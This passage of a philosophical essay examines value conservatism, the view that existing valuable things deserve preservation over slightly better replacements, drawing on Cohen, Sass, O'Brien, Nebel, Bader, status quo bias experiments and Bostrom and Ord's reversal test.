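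Someone who refuses a substitute during an experiment may accept one later. Matthes discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Kraut in which somebody takes away the blanket of Linus, the boy in the *Peanuts* cartoons. Linus at first rejects every substitute, but within days he becomes more receptive. An object that first seemed irreplaceable may therefore turn out to have been only very hard to replace.

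### New histories and bad ones

A replacement begins to acquire a history as soon as it exists. Chapman (2006) describes a strict view, held by some critics of restoration, that natural value lies in the historical continuity of natural processes and that human interference permanently destroys it. If that were all that mattered, nobody would have a reason to spare the planted mountain ash, since a second planting would be no less natural than the first. Light makes this point against Elliot, who accepts that restored places can gain value over time. Light imagines an old restoration that has become a corridor for endangered animals between two areas of wilderness. The old restoration is now part of a larger natural system, and replacing it with a newer one would be a poor exchange.

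People can also give a restored place a history by working on it. Light (2006), in *Ethics and Ecological Restoration*, describes the Chicago Wilderness project, which at its height attracted 2,500 to 3,000 volunteers a year to restore 17,000 acres of oak savannah. He suggests that if several generations of a family work on the same site, it may come to link them, as his grandfather's glasses link him to his grandfather.

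Age won't necessarily make the replacement as valuable as the original, because the original would have kept ageing too. The history of the company's dunes will also always include the mine. But the replacement's new history is a reason to keep it, even if some people want the original back. Restorers at Cap Sauers in Illinois wanted an oak savannah, so they used fire, saws and herbicide to clear shrubs and young trees that had grown up since grazing ended around 1940. Hettinger summarizes the case of critics who think the region probably wasn't savannah before European settlement, and that the restorers were destroying something more natural than what they were creating.

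A human origin can also add value. Elliot says that we may value a city or a dam for the human achievement it represents, so the origin of a new building or statue may add to its value from the first day.

Other origins make a thing less valuable. Elliot imagines treasuring a delicate carving and then learning that someone was killed for the bone it is made from. He would value it less, and most people would rather own a copy in some other material. But people can also value a remnant of an atrocity as a reminder and a warning, as Matthes notes, so a terrible history is not always a reason to get rid of something. The fence of a prison camp may be worth keeping for that purpose, and a new fence made of the same kind of wire could not replace it.

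## Checking that existence itself gives the reason

An old thing is often worth more than its replacement once we count its history. A maximizing consequentialist will then keep it too, so the case is no evidence for value conservatism. To test whether a thing's existence is itself a reason to keep it, we need a case in which the replacement is better even with everything counted and we still have a reason to refuse it.

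### Lincoln's pen

Sass argues that many of the usual cases fail this check. A consequentialist can say that the pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation has final value because of what Lincoln did with it. For a historic building, the consequentialist adds the final value of its beauty, rarity and history to its instrumental value, such as the pleasure and knowledge it gives visitors, and keeps the building only if the total is greater than the replacement's.

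Value conservatives have no rule as simple as this. They admit that some old things should go, so they need to explain which ones. If they answer that a thing must have enough history or beauty to be worth keeping, they sound much like the consequentialist, who already counts both. They could insist that we ought to keep certain things and that nothing explains why, but this wouldn't give the consequentialist the explanation they asked for.

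### Two buildings

Conservatives can try to avoid this problem by fixing the values in advance. Sass imagines an old building that is valuable for its history, beauty and place in a culture, and a possible new one that would be valuable as a convenient office where people get more done. Once all costs and benefits are counted, the two are worth the same. A consequentialist has to say that the reasons for keeping and replacing the old building are equally strong. Many people will think the reason for keeping it is stronger, and that demolishing it would be more regrettable than never building the new one.

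Suppose the new building is better by 0.1 units. If the reason to keep the old one was stronger when their values were equal, such a small gain may not outweigh it. A gain of 0.01 or 0.001 is even less likely to. Yet a consequentialist has to say that we should replace the old building even for a gain of 0.001.

The buildings may be hard to compare, which would explain why a small gain doesn't decide the matter, but not why people lean towards the old building. Someone torn between careers in law and music, for example, might stay torn if the law firm offered slightly more money.

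The consequentialist has a better reply, that people who favour the old building accept the stipulation that the two are equal but still tacitly rate the old one higher. This reply relies on a simple account of reasons, on which the weight of a reason for or against an action matches the value the action would gain or lose. If our ordinary idea of value works like this, anyone who sees more reason to keep the old building also thinks it is more valuable, whatever the example stipulates.

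This is probably true of many people, because it is hard to take made-up figures seriously. But if consequentialists give this reply in every case, no judgment could count against them. Moore's early definition of duty had a similar defect, since it made the maximizing principle true by definition. Sass doubts that the simple account is true by definition, because the kind of value at stake might matter as well as the amount. But he finds the account plausible and economical, and grants that it may be up to the conservative to refute it.

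### The cathedral and the theme park

Sass looks for a refutation by comparing the reason to preserve a thing with the reason to create it. Suppose a town can keep its cathedral or replace it with a theme park, which would bring in money and give the children something to do. Many people would keep the cathedral. Now suppose the town has no cathedral and must choose between building one and building the park. The new cathedral would be very similar to the one in the first case and would eventually acquire the same kind of historical significance. To keep the comparison fair, Sass supposes that the park would not open until the cathedral had acquired that significance. In this case, the town might reasonably build the park.

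If people were tacitly rating the cathedral above the park, they should want to build it as well as keep it. Sass illustrates the pattern with the following weights:

| | Reason to preserve it | Reason to create it |
|---|---|---|
| Cathedral | 98 | 90 |
| Theme park | 95 | 95 |

A town with a cathedral should keep it, because 98 is more than 95, but a town without one should build the park, because 95 is more than 90.

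These figures are weights of reasons, so Sass still has to show that the cathedral is less valuable than the park. If a thing's value matches the reason to create it, the park is worth 5 units more. If its value matches the average of the reasons to create and to preserve it, the cathedral is worth 94 and the park 95. Either way, the first town has more reason to keep the less valuable thing. But if value matched only the reason to preserve, the cathedral would be worth more and the consequentialist would keep it too. Sass finds this view of value very implausible, since consequentialists usually ask what it would be desirable to bring into existence.

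A consequentialist could also say that existence adds value, so a standing cathedral is worth more than an unbuilt one. Sass finds this odd, because philosophers don't usually regard existence as one of a thing's properties. If the consequentialist says instead that having existed for a while adds value, they would have to explain why it does so for a cathedral when it doesn't seem to for a cinema.

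The example has another weakness. Only people in the first town have a cathedral to miss, so a consequentialist who counts their unhappiness at losing it might also keep the cathedral there and build the park in the second town. For a fair test, the park has to be better even after we subtract the distress of everyone who loved the cathedral.

### Respect for a heritage, and virtue

If there is a stronger reason to preserve some things than to create them, something should explain it. Sass first proposes respect for a cultural and historical heritage, the events, traditions, people and ideals a society has inherited. He uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of *recognition respect*, giving something its due weight when deciding what to do. If a town tore down a war memorial to build a theme park, it would show gross disrespect for its heritage and for the war dead. If it had no memorial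 yet, it could build the park and put up a much smaller memorial without insulting anyone, because an unbuilt memorial isn't yet part of its heritage. Sass adds that people respect a heritage mainly by looking after what belongs to it, not by putting up as many monuments as they can.

His other proposal is that a connection with one's heritage is a virtue, or part of a good life. Someone who lives among historic buildings, museums and local traditions but takes no interest in them seems to be missing something. A society without any of these things would also be lacking, because its members could not develop such a connection.

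The appeal to virtue seems weaker than the appeal to respect, because a replacement may connect people with their heritage better than the original did. Sass imagines a town with room for only one memorial, which replaces a small memorial to a small war with a large memorial to a much more important war. He thinks the townspeople should still deeply regret the loss. Respect explains this regret better, because they had a duty to the small memorial that they failed to fulfil, even if a stronger duty overrode it.

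A consequentialist could count respect, or the heritage itself, as one more good to promote. Sass replies that this would make the theory less simple, and simplicity was one of its main advantages. The consequentialist would also have to explain why a town can't produce more respect just by putting up more monuments.

Neither proposal shows that existence itself gives a reason. Sass limits his conclusion to historically significant things, and doubts that age alone is enough. A building that is merely 150 years old might not be worth keeping if a nice hotel could replace it, but it might be if somebody had signed an important treaty there. The sculptor's old bronze commemorates nothing, so respect for heritage gives no reason to keep it.

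### All Souls and different kinds of value

O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, raises a parallel doubt about Cohen's own examples, arguing that our judgments about them don't favour conservatism over standard views of value. One such view is *pluralism*, which holds that there are several kinds of value. If All Souls became a more productive research institute, it would gain one kind of value and lose another, such as that of its peculiar traditions. A pluralist can regret that loss even if the gain is larger, just as someone who moves inland for a better job can miss the sea.

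Pluralism also helps explain an example of Sass's in which a painter reworks a good painting into a great one. It would be nasty to reproach an art lover for crying over the good painting, but colleagues might worry about an executive who was deeply upset when a slightly larger, better-lit office replaced the old one. Sass explains the difference by the respect we owe to some things. But he also says a critic would mention features of the good painting that the painter couldn't reproduce in the great one. A pluralist would expect people to regret losing those features, but not to regret losing the old office, since the new one does everything the old one did. Nebel's example of Princess Diana's two dresses also fits pluralism, since the dresses are valuable in the same way.

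Pluralism more easily explains why people would regret the reform than why they should refuse it. If the reformed college would be better overall, a pluralist who wants to maximize value should accept the reform and regret what was lost. Someone who thinks All Souls should refuse has to either deny that the reformed college would be better overall or give a further reason for refusing.

### Mirrored Histories

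O'Brien therefore looks for a case that ordinary views of value can't explain so easily. As Quigley describes it, slightly simplified, we compare two histories of the universe, each with an infinite past and future. In the first, a valuable thing exists throughout the past, ceases to exist at a certain moment and never returns. In the second, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. Leaving our own interests aside, do we have any reason to prefer one history to the other?

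This case isolates conservatism because so much is the same in both histories. There is only one valuable thing, so we can't be tacitly rating it above another. It has the same kinds of value in each history and exists for equally long. Its age doesn't explain a preference for the second history either, because in the first it has an infinite past at every moment it exists, whereas in the second it starts out new. Someone who prefers the second history seems to be responding to the fact that in the first, a valuable thing exists and is then lost. O'Brien argues that if we share Cohen's conservative attitude, our judgment about this case supports Cohen's thesis over a wide range of other views.

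Another possible explanation is that people prefer the second history because they imagine living after that moment and would like to have the thing around. O'Brien answers this by stipulating that the person choosing will coexist with the thing for their whole life either way. Either it began to exist just before they became conscious and will last forever, or it has always existed and will stop existing just after they lose consciousness.

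Even so, one history has much more of the thing's existence still to come than the other, and people often prefer good things to be in the future. They would rather have a holiday next week than have had it last week. To set this preference aside, they can try to compare the two histories from outside time, treating no part of either as still to come.

Some people may also just like things to improve, and the first history goes from something valuable to nothing, while the second goes from nothing to something valuable. We could keep the first from getting worse by having an equally valuable thing appear when the original disappears. But we would then have two things to compare, and we might again be tacitly rating one of them higher.

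Quigley accepts that O'Brien has isolated a purely conservative intuition, but doubts it is strong enough to explain how much people care about keeping things. Cohen thought every sane person is conservative to some degree, but Quigley isn't sure we would question the sanity of someone who said that all that matters is how long the valuable thing exists. So Cohen probably had more in mind than this intuition. O'Brien is aware of the problem, and presents the case partly as a way to test how strong the intuition is. Someone who feels nothing about the two histories but would fight to save her local cathedral probably has another reason for fighting.

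### Whether only destruction is bad

One rival explanation fits Mirrored Histories as well as conservatism does. Perhaps it is bad when a valuable thing perishes but not when one has yet to exist, and existing things deserve no extra weight. Only the first history includes the loss of a valuable thing.

The two views differ over whether to make new things. Suppose every bronze statue eventually perishes. If the sculptor keeps the old statue and makes nothing, one statue will perish. If he melts it to cast the new one, two will perish, the old one now and the new one later. But two will also perish if he keeps the old statue and casts the new one from fresh metal. So if only the number of losses matters, he has as much reason not to cast a second statue from fresh metal as he has not to melt the first. Hardly anyone who wants to save the old statue would accept this.

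Defenders of this explanation could add that it is worse for a thing to perish early. But that would give us a reason to make existing things last, which is very close to conservatism. They could say instead that only destruction by a person is bad. This is similar to the reason Hurka described for not destroying things, and it may well explain why most people object to what the sculptor is doing. But it doesn't explain a preference between two histories in which nobody destroys anything.

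According to Bader, Cohen distinguished his view from a rule against destroying things, because conservatism sometimes also requires us to preserve them. Suppose a fire that nobody started is about to melt the old statue, and the metal will run into a mould and form a slightly finer one. If a passer-by who could easily put the fire out has a reason to do so, the objection to melting the statue isn't only an objection to what the sculptor does.

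### What counts as existing

Conservatives also have to explain which things count as existing. Their principle could favour any of the following:

- **C1:** things that exist at some time.
- **C2:** things that exist now.
- **C3:** things that exist whatever we do.

C1 doesn't give the old statue a secure advantage, because if the sculptor makes the new statue, it too will have existed at some time and will have the same claim to special treatment.

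C2 favours the old statue, but it doesn't cover things that we know will exist later. Quigley supposes that something valuable will come into existence in the next few years, and that we can act now to prevent its destruction in the distant future, when it will be very old. Protecting it seems conservative, but C2 gives us no reason to do so, because the thing doesn't exist yet.

C3 handles both cases. A thing is *independently existing* if it exists or will exist whatever the person deciding chooses. The old statue exists whether or not the sculptor melts it, but the new one will exist only if he makes it. According to Quigley, one version of O'Brien's principle favours independently existing things, on the grounds that we are in a sense guaranteed their value and so should take account of it. Bader thinks Cohen also meant "independently existing" by "existing".

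As Quigley points out, C3 doesn't solve the problem of restoring lost things. Once their value is lost, it seems irrelevant that it was guaranteed. A person might also have reason to restore something that existed only because she chose to make it, and that thing was never guaranteed.

Whether something exists independently also depends on who is deciding. If a city council can choose whether to build a new museum wing, the wing doesn't exist independently for the council. It does exist independently for a curator who has no say but knows that the council will build it.

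### When some replacement is certain

Suppose a city is going to replace its old bridge with an arched one, and nothing you do can prevent it. Both bridges exist independently of what you do, so C3 favours both. Bader concludes that if it favours them equally, you have no reason to regret losing the old bridge beyond any difference in how good the two are. It is less clear whether you should delay the work if you can. A delay would give the old bridge more time, but might fail to respect the new one.

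Now suppose that the city will certainly replace the bridge, but you get to choose between an arched bridge and a suspension bridge. One of them will exist whatever you do, but which one depends on your choice. Bader thinks that if you had nothing to regret when you knew which bridge was coming, you have nothing to regret here either. It would be strange if getting to pick the design made the old bridge a greater loss.

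If so, it matters only that some future thing will fill the slot, not which one does. This is awkward for a conservative, since Cohen objected that maximizers treat valuable things as interchangeable.

A conservative could deny that certainty about the replacement removes the reason for regret. People mourn a grandmother even if they have long known that she was dying and that a grandchild was on the way. The child matters just as much, but that doesn't make up for her death. Bader's argument works best if existing things have extra value, because the new bridge's extra value can then offset the old one's. He thinks Cohen understood the idea this way, and suggests it would be more promising to say that existing things have a status we should respect. A city that respects its old bridge in this sense can still regret losing it, no matter which bridge replaces it.

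### A proposal to pull down a market hall

Suppose a council wants to replace an old market hall with flats, and its report values the hall at 80 and the flats at 90. The hall's defenders should first ask what the 80 includes. If it leaves out the hall's part in the town's history and the friendships among its traders, and these are worth another 15, then the hall is worth 95 and the council should keep it on ordinary consequentialist grounds, without having to accept value conservatism. As Sass says, the consequentialist's rule is simple to state but may be hard to apply, because people often have to judge value by intuition.

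If the flats still rank higher on the council's figures, residents can imagine an empty site where they could build either the flats or a hall that would come to have the same history and be loved just as much. If they would build the hall, they probably don't believe the figures, and the council should find out what it has left out. If they would build the flats but still wouldn't pull down the existing hall, they may have a reason to favour preserving things over creating them.

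They should then say what that reason is, because different reasons support different decisions. Respect for the town's heritage is no reason to keep a hall where nothing notable happened, and an objection to demolition is no reason to repair the roof. A resident relies on the hall's existence alone only if she would also save a hall that had no notable past and that nobody cared about. She would have to save it even from a storm that would clear the site for something slightly better.

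Residents should also ask what the council has already decided. If the council first votes to put something new on the site and later asks residents to choose between flats and a hotel, keeping the hall is no longer an option. Anyone who wants to save the hall has to object before the first vote.

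## Checking whether the preference is only a bias

Someone who would save a building with no history, even from a storm, may have recognized a reason to keep existing things, or she may just dislike change. Peter Singer raised this doubt at the 2008 workshop. Psychologists and economists have tested it since the 1980s by changing which option people think they already have and keeping everything else the same.

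### Inherited investments

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them studying business. In one question, the student inherits a fortune from a great-uncle and chooses between investing in a moderately risky company, a riskier one, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the neutral version, the fortune is cash. In the other versions, the great-uncle has already put much of it into one of the four, and moving it costs almost nothing. In the neutral version, 32 per cent of students chose municipal bonds. The share was 47 per cent when the great-uncle had already invested in them, and 21 per cent when he had invested in something else.

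The groups behind these figures were small, but most options in the other questions followed the same pattern. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarized it with two equations. If a share *n* of people choose an option in the neutral version, then the share who choose it is roughly

- 0.17 + 0.83*n* when it is the status quo, and
- 0.83*n* when something else is the status quo.

Two equally popular options would therefore split about 59 to 41 in favour of the existing one. Being the existing option raises the share of an option that 10 per cent would otherwise choose to about 25 per cent, but adds very little to one that 90 per cent would choose. So the bias has most influence when people have no strong preference. This is awkward for value conservatives, because they disagree with maximizers only when the replacement is slightly better, and someone who can hardly tell a statue worth 100 from one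 worth 101 is easily swayed by the bias.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They found good support for the bias in the questions about investments, a safety budget and a choice of college jobs, but little in the one about the colour of a new car. They suggest that changing the colour is free and its result is certain, whereas someone changing jobs might expect to have to move house and make new friends. If so, some of what looks like bias is a sensible response to drawbacks of switching that the question didn't mention. But this can't easily explain the result for inherited investments, since that question said the costs of switching were insignificant.

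### Mugs and chocolate

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler tested whether people value a thing more as soon as they own it. They first had 44 students at Cornell University trade tokens redeemable for cash. Economic theory predicted 11 trades in each of three rounds, and the students made 12, 11 and 10. The experimenters then gave every other student a coffee mug that sold for $6 in the campus bookstore. Since they had handed out the mugs without regard to who liked them, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands in each round. Over four rounds the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The typical owner wanted $5.25 for a mug, while the typical buyer would pay less than $3.

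Another experiment added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and could take either a mug or a sum of money. They were in the same position as the owners, because everyone would go home with one or the other. The median owner valued the mug at $7.12, and the median chooser at $3.12. Kahneman and his co-authors also report an experiment by Knetsch that used no money. Of the students given a mug, 89 per cent kept it when they could have swapped it for a bar of Swiss chocolate. Of those given the chocolate, only 10 per cent swapped it for a mug. In a third class, where students could choose between the two, 56 per cent took the mug.

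This is the *endowment effect*, and economists have argued about its cause. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Is the Endowment Effect Real?*, Plott and Zeiler conclude that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices comes from experimental procedures, not from a basic feature of people's preferences. But when Fehr and colleagues tried to confirm this in 2015, the gap for mugs did not disappear, according to FORRT's *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

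Other work suggests that the effect depends on how people think about the thing they own. *Possession, Feelings of Ownership and the Endowment Effect* describes studies in which people valued an object more the longer they had owned it, but showed no such effect for goods they held to trade. In Ho and Nagler's online experiment (*Does Altruism Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, 2025), giving to charity beforehand reduced the effect.

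The students had owned their mugs for only a few minutes, so the experiments are not evidence about a grandmother's kettle. But they show that people can be reluctant to part with something before they have any history with it, so reluctance alone is poor evidence that the thing deserves to be kept.

### Taking existence as a sign of quality

The sculptor's old statue has no owner, so an endowment effect can't explain why people want to spare it. They might want to spare it because they treat the fact that something exists as evidence that it is good. The psychologist Scott Eidelman and his colleagues report four studies showing this tendency, in a summary quoted in the blog post *Status Quo Institution Bias*. Participants rated an existing state of affairs more favourably than an alternative, and found a shape more attractive when the experimenters described it as more common.

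Age had a similar effect. *Longer is Better?* describes experiments in which Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall told people how long a policy, a medical practice, a painting, a tree or a product had existed. Participants rated it more highly the older they thought it was, often without realizing that age had influenced them.

Age can be evidence of quality, since a medical practice that has lasted for centuries has had time to fail. But survival is a poor guide where nobody was testing for quality, and Tworek and Cimpian point out that slavery and child labour were common through much of history. Not everyone favours long-standing things, either. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* reports that people who resist change do, while people who welcome change rate such things *less* favourably.

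This bias affects the values people assign when they judge a replacement. If someone rates the old statue at 100 partly because it exists, and then adds a premium because it exists, she counts the same fact twice.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, designed a way to detect this kind of bias in moral judgments. By "status quo bias" they mean a mistaken preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. Their main example is a safe, affordable genetic treatment that would make people more intelligent. The test has four steps:

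1. Find people who think that a change in some quantity would have bad consequences overall. In this case, they think it would be bad to raise human intelligence.
2. Ask them about a change in the other direction. Would it be good to lower intelligence by some equally safe method?
3. If they say that this would be bad too, ask them why the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it.
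4. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning is that a quantity such as intelligence could have many levels, and only a few of them can be better than the levels on either side. It would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were one of those few.

People can sometimes explain why the current amount of something happens to be best. Evolution has probably given human hearts about the right size for human bodies. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would mean altering clothes, vehicles and buildings. A change may also carry a small chance of disaster. Bostrom and Ord don't think such explanations work for intelligence, because people now face demands that their ancestors didn't, they would have to adjust only once, and cleverer people might prevent more disasters than they caused.

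A person can also pass the test by favouring the opposite change. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, seems to think parents already have too much influence over what their children are like. The US President's Council on Bioethics, by contrast, worried about much longer lives but did not want shorter ones, and Bostrom and Ord complain that it never explained why the present length should be best.

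### The double reversal test

Their second test helps when people appeal to costs or risks that are hard to estimate. It uses the same treatment:

1. A poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but the treatment would raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the harm. Should people take it? Nearly everyone will say yes.
2. Years later, the poison is about to disappear. The effects of the treatment are permanent, so people will become more intelligent than they have ever been. Should they add more poison to the water to prevent this? Nearly everyone will say no.
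3. If it is better to let intelligence rise in the second step, then it would probably have been good to use the treatment even if there had never been any poison.

The test separates two meanings people may give "the status quo", the present level of intelligence and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. Both count against an ordinary proposal for enhancement. They conflict in the second step, where the level stays the same only if somebody intervenes. Bostrom and Ord argue that anyone who refuses to add the poison has already taken the drawbacks and risks of higher intelligence into account.

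### How a conservative can pass

A value conservative can give a reason for opposing changes for the better as well as changes for the worse. If a sculptor melts down a statue to cast a new one, the old statue is gone, whether the new one is more beautiful or less. Someone can object to both changes because she thinks each destroys something valuable, without believing that the old statue had the ideal amount of beauty.

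Cohen denied that the test applied to his view, because Bostrom and Ord had limited their argument to judgments about consequences, whereas he opposed judging actions only by their consequences. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu later suspected that his conservatism nonetheless expressed status quo bias. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, shares their suspicion and finds Cohen's answer inadequate, because the world may be better in one respect when people do what they have reason to do, including preserving valuable things. He thinks conservatives should answer the test directly. For example, they can say that making people more or less intelligent would damage an existing way of life. This gives them some reason to oppose both changes, although the benefits of greater intelligence may outweigh that reason.

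The answer works only for changes that would damage or destroy something. Suppose the same person also objects to cleaning a century of soot off the statue, but wouldn't want anyone to add more soot. Cleaning it destroys nothing she has said she values, so she needs another reason to object. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognize, and that they missed a way of meeting its burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord say that the test gives a less definite result when the proposed change is very large. It therefore works better for a proposal to admit ten more students to a college than for one to turn the college into a hotel.

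The double reversal test is harder for the conservative. The poison and the treatment have cancelled each other out for years, so people still have the way of life they always had. If the poison then disappears, that way of life is threatened as much as it would have been by the treatment alone. So if there is a reason to preserve it, there is some reason to keep poisoning the water. The conservative can say that the benefits of greater intelligence easily outweigh this reason, but then they probably outweighed it in the original case too. Or she can say that poisoning people is wrong in a way that withholding a treatment isn't. That is a good objection to the poison, and Bostrom and Ord allow for it, but it concerns how people may treat one another and doesn't support keeping things as they are.

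So conservatives have a reason for their preference, as the reversal test requires. Whether it is a good reason depends on the arguments for value conservatism, which the test doesn't address.

### Nebel's defence of the bias

Nebel argues that status quo bias is sometimes rational. He defines it more neutrally than Bostrom and Ord do, as a tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo. A good sign of the bias is that we would lose the preference if we learned that the state was not the status quo.

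Nebel begins with *subjective* theories, which hold that things are worth preferring only in relation to what a person already wants. These theories let us criticize a preference for being arbitrary or resting on ignorance, but not for having the wrong object. Many economists accept a theory like this and also regard status quo bias as irrational, but Nebel argues that they can't consistently hold both views.

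Economists might say that a fully informed person wouldn't have the bias. But experimenters have found it where people seem to know as much about the alternatives as about the status quo. Economists could require people to ignore which option is the status quo, but that would only assume that being the status quo is irrelevant.

They might instead call the bias arbitrary. Nebel tests this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will happen on a Tuesday. This seems irrational because nothing about Tuesdays makes pain matter less, but a subjectivist can't appeal to such facts about what matters. She could say that the man's preference relies on an artificial category, as does a wish to collect things that are either green and first seen before the year 3000 or blue and first seen afterwards. But "existing now" isn't artificial in that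 way. It resembles "happening to me", and few people think it irrational for someone to care especially about what happens to them.

*Objective* theories hold that reasons for a preference come from the things preferred. Here Nebel relies on Cohen's principle, which he illustrates with the Book of Job. God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more, but Job still has reason to regret the exchange. If Cohen's principle is true, someone who prefers the status quo because it contains something valuable is responding to a real reason, which would not exist if that thing didn't.

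This also explains how a person can consistently prefer the old statue while it stands, even though she would have preferred the new one if the sculptor had made that one first. Different things exist in the two cases, so she has different reasons. Knetsch's students showed the same pattern with their mugs and chocolate, but a mug is valuable only because it is useful, so Cohen's principle doesn't justify their preference. Nebel doesn't think the principle justifies the Americans who protested when Coca-Cola replaced its drink with a sweeter one in 1985 either, unless the original recipe was part of their culture and valuable for its own sake.

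A more serious worry is that people can come to prefer even terrible circumstances, as in Amartya Sen's example of a dominated housewife who adapts her wishes to her situation. Nebel replies that domination gives her reasons to want to escape it, whatever she has come to prefer. He also warns that people may give the conservative principle too much weight or use it to rationalize injustice.

### Whether the explanation undermines the intuition

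Nebel's paper shows that a preference for existing things can be rational *if* Cohen's principle is true, but it offers no new argument for the principle. People usually support the principle with their judgments about cases such as the statue, and the experiments may explain those judgments whether or not the principle is true. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* makes this objection, calling the view a "direct theoretical embodiment" of status quo bias. Its author concedes that the principle is extremely intuitive, and quotes Chappell, who calls the case for it the best objection to utilitarianism he has encountered.

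We can't learn a room's temperature from a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, even if the room happens to be at 20 degrees. Similarly, if people would want to keep the statue whether or not there was a reason to, their wish to keep it is not evidence of a reason. Answering that the wish is rational because Cohen's principle is true would be circular if the wish is the main evidence for the principle.

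The biases weaken the intuition only to the extent that they explain it. Mirrored Histories, O'Brien's comparison of two complete histories of the universe, seems to avoid status quo bias because neither history is the way things are now. But it may not avoid *loss aversion*, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. When told that one programme would certainly save 200 people, 72 per cent of participants chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When told that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22 per cent chose it. Someone who prefers the history in which a valuable thing appears to the one in which it perishes may be reacting similarly.

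Janhonen suggests in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* that such inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. That is a reason for caution when a replacement might fail, but it doesn't apply to the sculptor, who is certain to succeed.

The better reply is to rely less on the intuition. Nebel's later argument that melting a statue is bad for the statue does not depend on how people feel about replacement. Similarly, if breaking an attachment hurts someone, it does so no matter how the attachment began. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) proposes that certain features of a thing directly justify conserving it, an approach meant to bypass status quo bias rather than defend it. A conservative who has only a feeling that the statue should stay has weak evidence for refusing to replace it with a slightly better one.

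### Signs of a bias

Suppose a school could paint over the mural in its hall with a better one, but several teachers object. We can check whether their preference is only a bias by changing one fact of the case at a time and seeing whether the preference changes as it would if their stated reason were the real one. This is more useful than asking them whether they are biased. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained their results to the students they had tested, most accepted that the group had shown a bias but doubted that they themselves had.

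**Ownership.** Teachers from another school could look at both designs. Even if they see no reason to keep the mural, the objectors may have a personal one, such as having helped to paint it. But if a teacher has barely looked at the mural and still can't bear to lose it, that preference is more like a student's attachment to a mug they were just given.

Suppose everyone thinks a school's mural dates from the 1930s, and then the school finds a receipt showing that it is twelve years old. A teacher who valued it as a record of the 1930s should now care less about it, but one who valued its beauty should care just as much. If she now finds it less beautiful, its supposed age was probably influencing her judgment.

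If the teachers who want to keep the mural are just as reluctant to replace a merely useful object, such as the photocopier, with a free one that works better, the mural's value probably isn't why they want to keep it.

**Changes that destroy nothing.** A teacher who objects to losing the mural has no reason to object to cleaning it or lighting it better. If she opposes these too, she may just dislike change.

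A less informative test is to ask whether the teachers would replace the finer mural with the present one if the finer one were already on the wall. Both a value conservative and a person with a simple bias would keep whatever was there. A teacher who would still choose the present mural probably thinks it is better, and she should say so, because the disagreement is then about the murals' quality.

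The same questions apply to the head teacher who wants the new mural. If the receipt makes her like the present mural more, she may have been undervaluing it because of its age.

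## How much better a replacement must be

A teacher who still wants to keep the mural after all these checks may have a genuine reason. The head teacher can answer that the reason may still be weak, and that the new mural is a good deal better. To settle the matter, they need to know how strong the reason is.

In a passage that Sass quotes, Cohen says that we fail to value a thing properly if we would give it up for anything "even slightly more valuable". The reason to keep the thing must therefore outweigh a slight improvement. Cohen also thought that a large enough improvement could justify replacing it, but he never said how large the improvement must be.

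### The formula

Bader writes the threshold as an inequality. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing and *y* the value of its replacement. Let Δ(*x*) be the *premium*, the extra weight that the existing thing gets because it exists. We should replace the old thing only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

Suppose the sculptor's old statue is worth 100 and its premium is 20. He should refuse to melt it for a statue worth 115, because the gain of 15 is less than the premium, but agree for one worth 130, because the gain is 30. At exactly 120, the reasons for melting it and keeping it balance. If the premium were zero, he would be following the maximizer's rule.

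The figure for *y* has to allow for the costs and risks of the change, which Nebel lists among the ordinary grounds for leaving things as they are. If recasting the bronze costs the equivalent of 12 units, a statue worth 130 is worth only 118 after that cost. If the casting has a one in five chance of failing and leaving only scrap, the new statue is worth 104 on average. The sculptor should refuse in both cases, though a maximizer would go ahead. If the casting were likely enough to fail, the maximizer would refuse too. A better furnace would then change the maximizer's mind, but it wouldn't change the premium the sculptor requires. So anyone who says that a replacement is "not enough of an improvement" should say whether she means that it might go wrong or that it would have to be much better even if it were sure to go right.

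### Finding a figure

Bader's formula is almost as simple as the consequentialist test that Sass challenges conservatives to match. But it cannot be applied until someone sets the premium, and a critic can ask why the premium should be 20 rather than 2 or 200.

Quigley suggests thinking of the preference for existing things as a multiplier. A moderate conservative might treat a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it is, so a statue worth 100 gets a premium of 20. An extreme conservative might treat it as three times as valuable and so refuse a replacement worth 290, which Quigley calls indefensible. The numbers are only illustrations, but the example shows that people can agree that some premiums are too high without agreeing on the right one. Hurka made a similar point in the comments on Harry Brighouse's post about Cohen's ingredients and proportions. One reader had asked for a cake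 that was 99 per cent sugar, and Hurka thought philosophers could at least rule that out.

Sass's example of the cathedral and the theme park suggests a way to estimate a premium. In his figures, the town's reason to preserve its cathedral weighs 98, and its reason to build a similar one would weigh 90. If the weight of the reason to build measures the cathedral's value, the premium is the difference, 8. The town should then refuse to replace the cathedral with a park worth 95, but agree to replace it with something worth 99. The park has no premium, because the reasons to build and to preserve it both weigh 95. Two things of roughly equal value can therefore have different premiums, so a rule that calculates the premium from value alone will be wrong about one of them.

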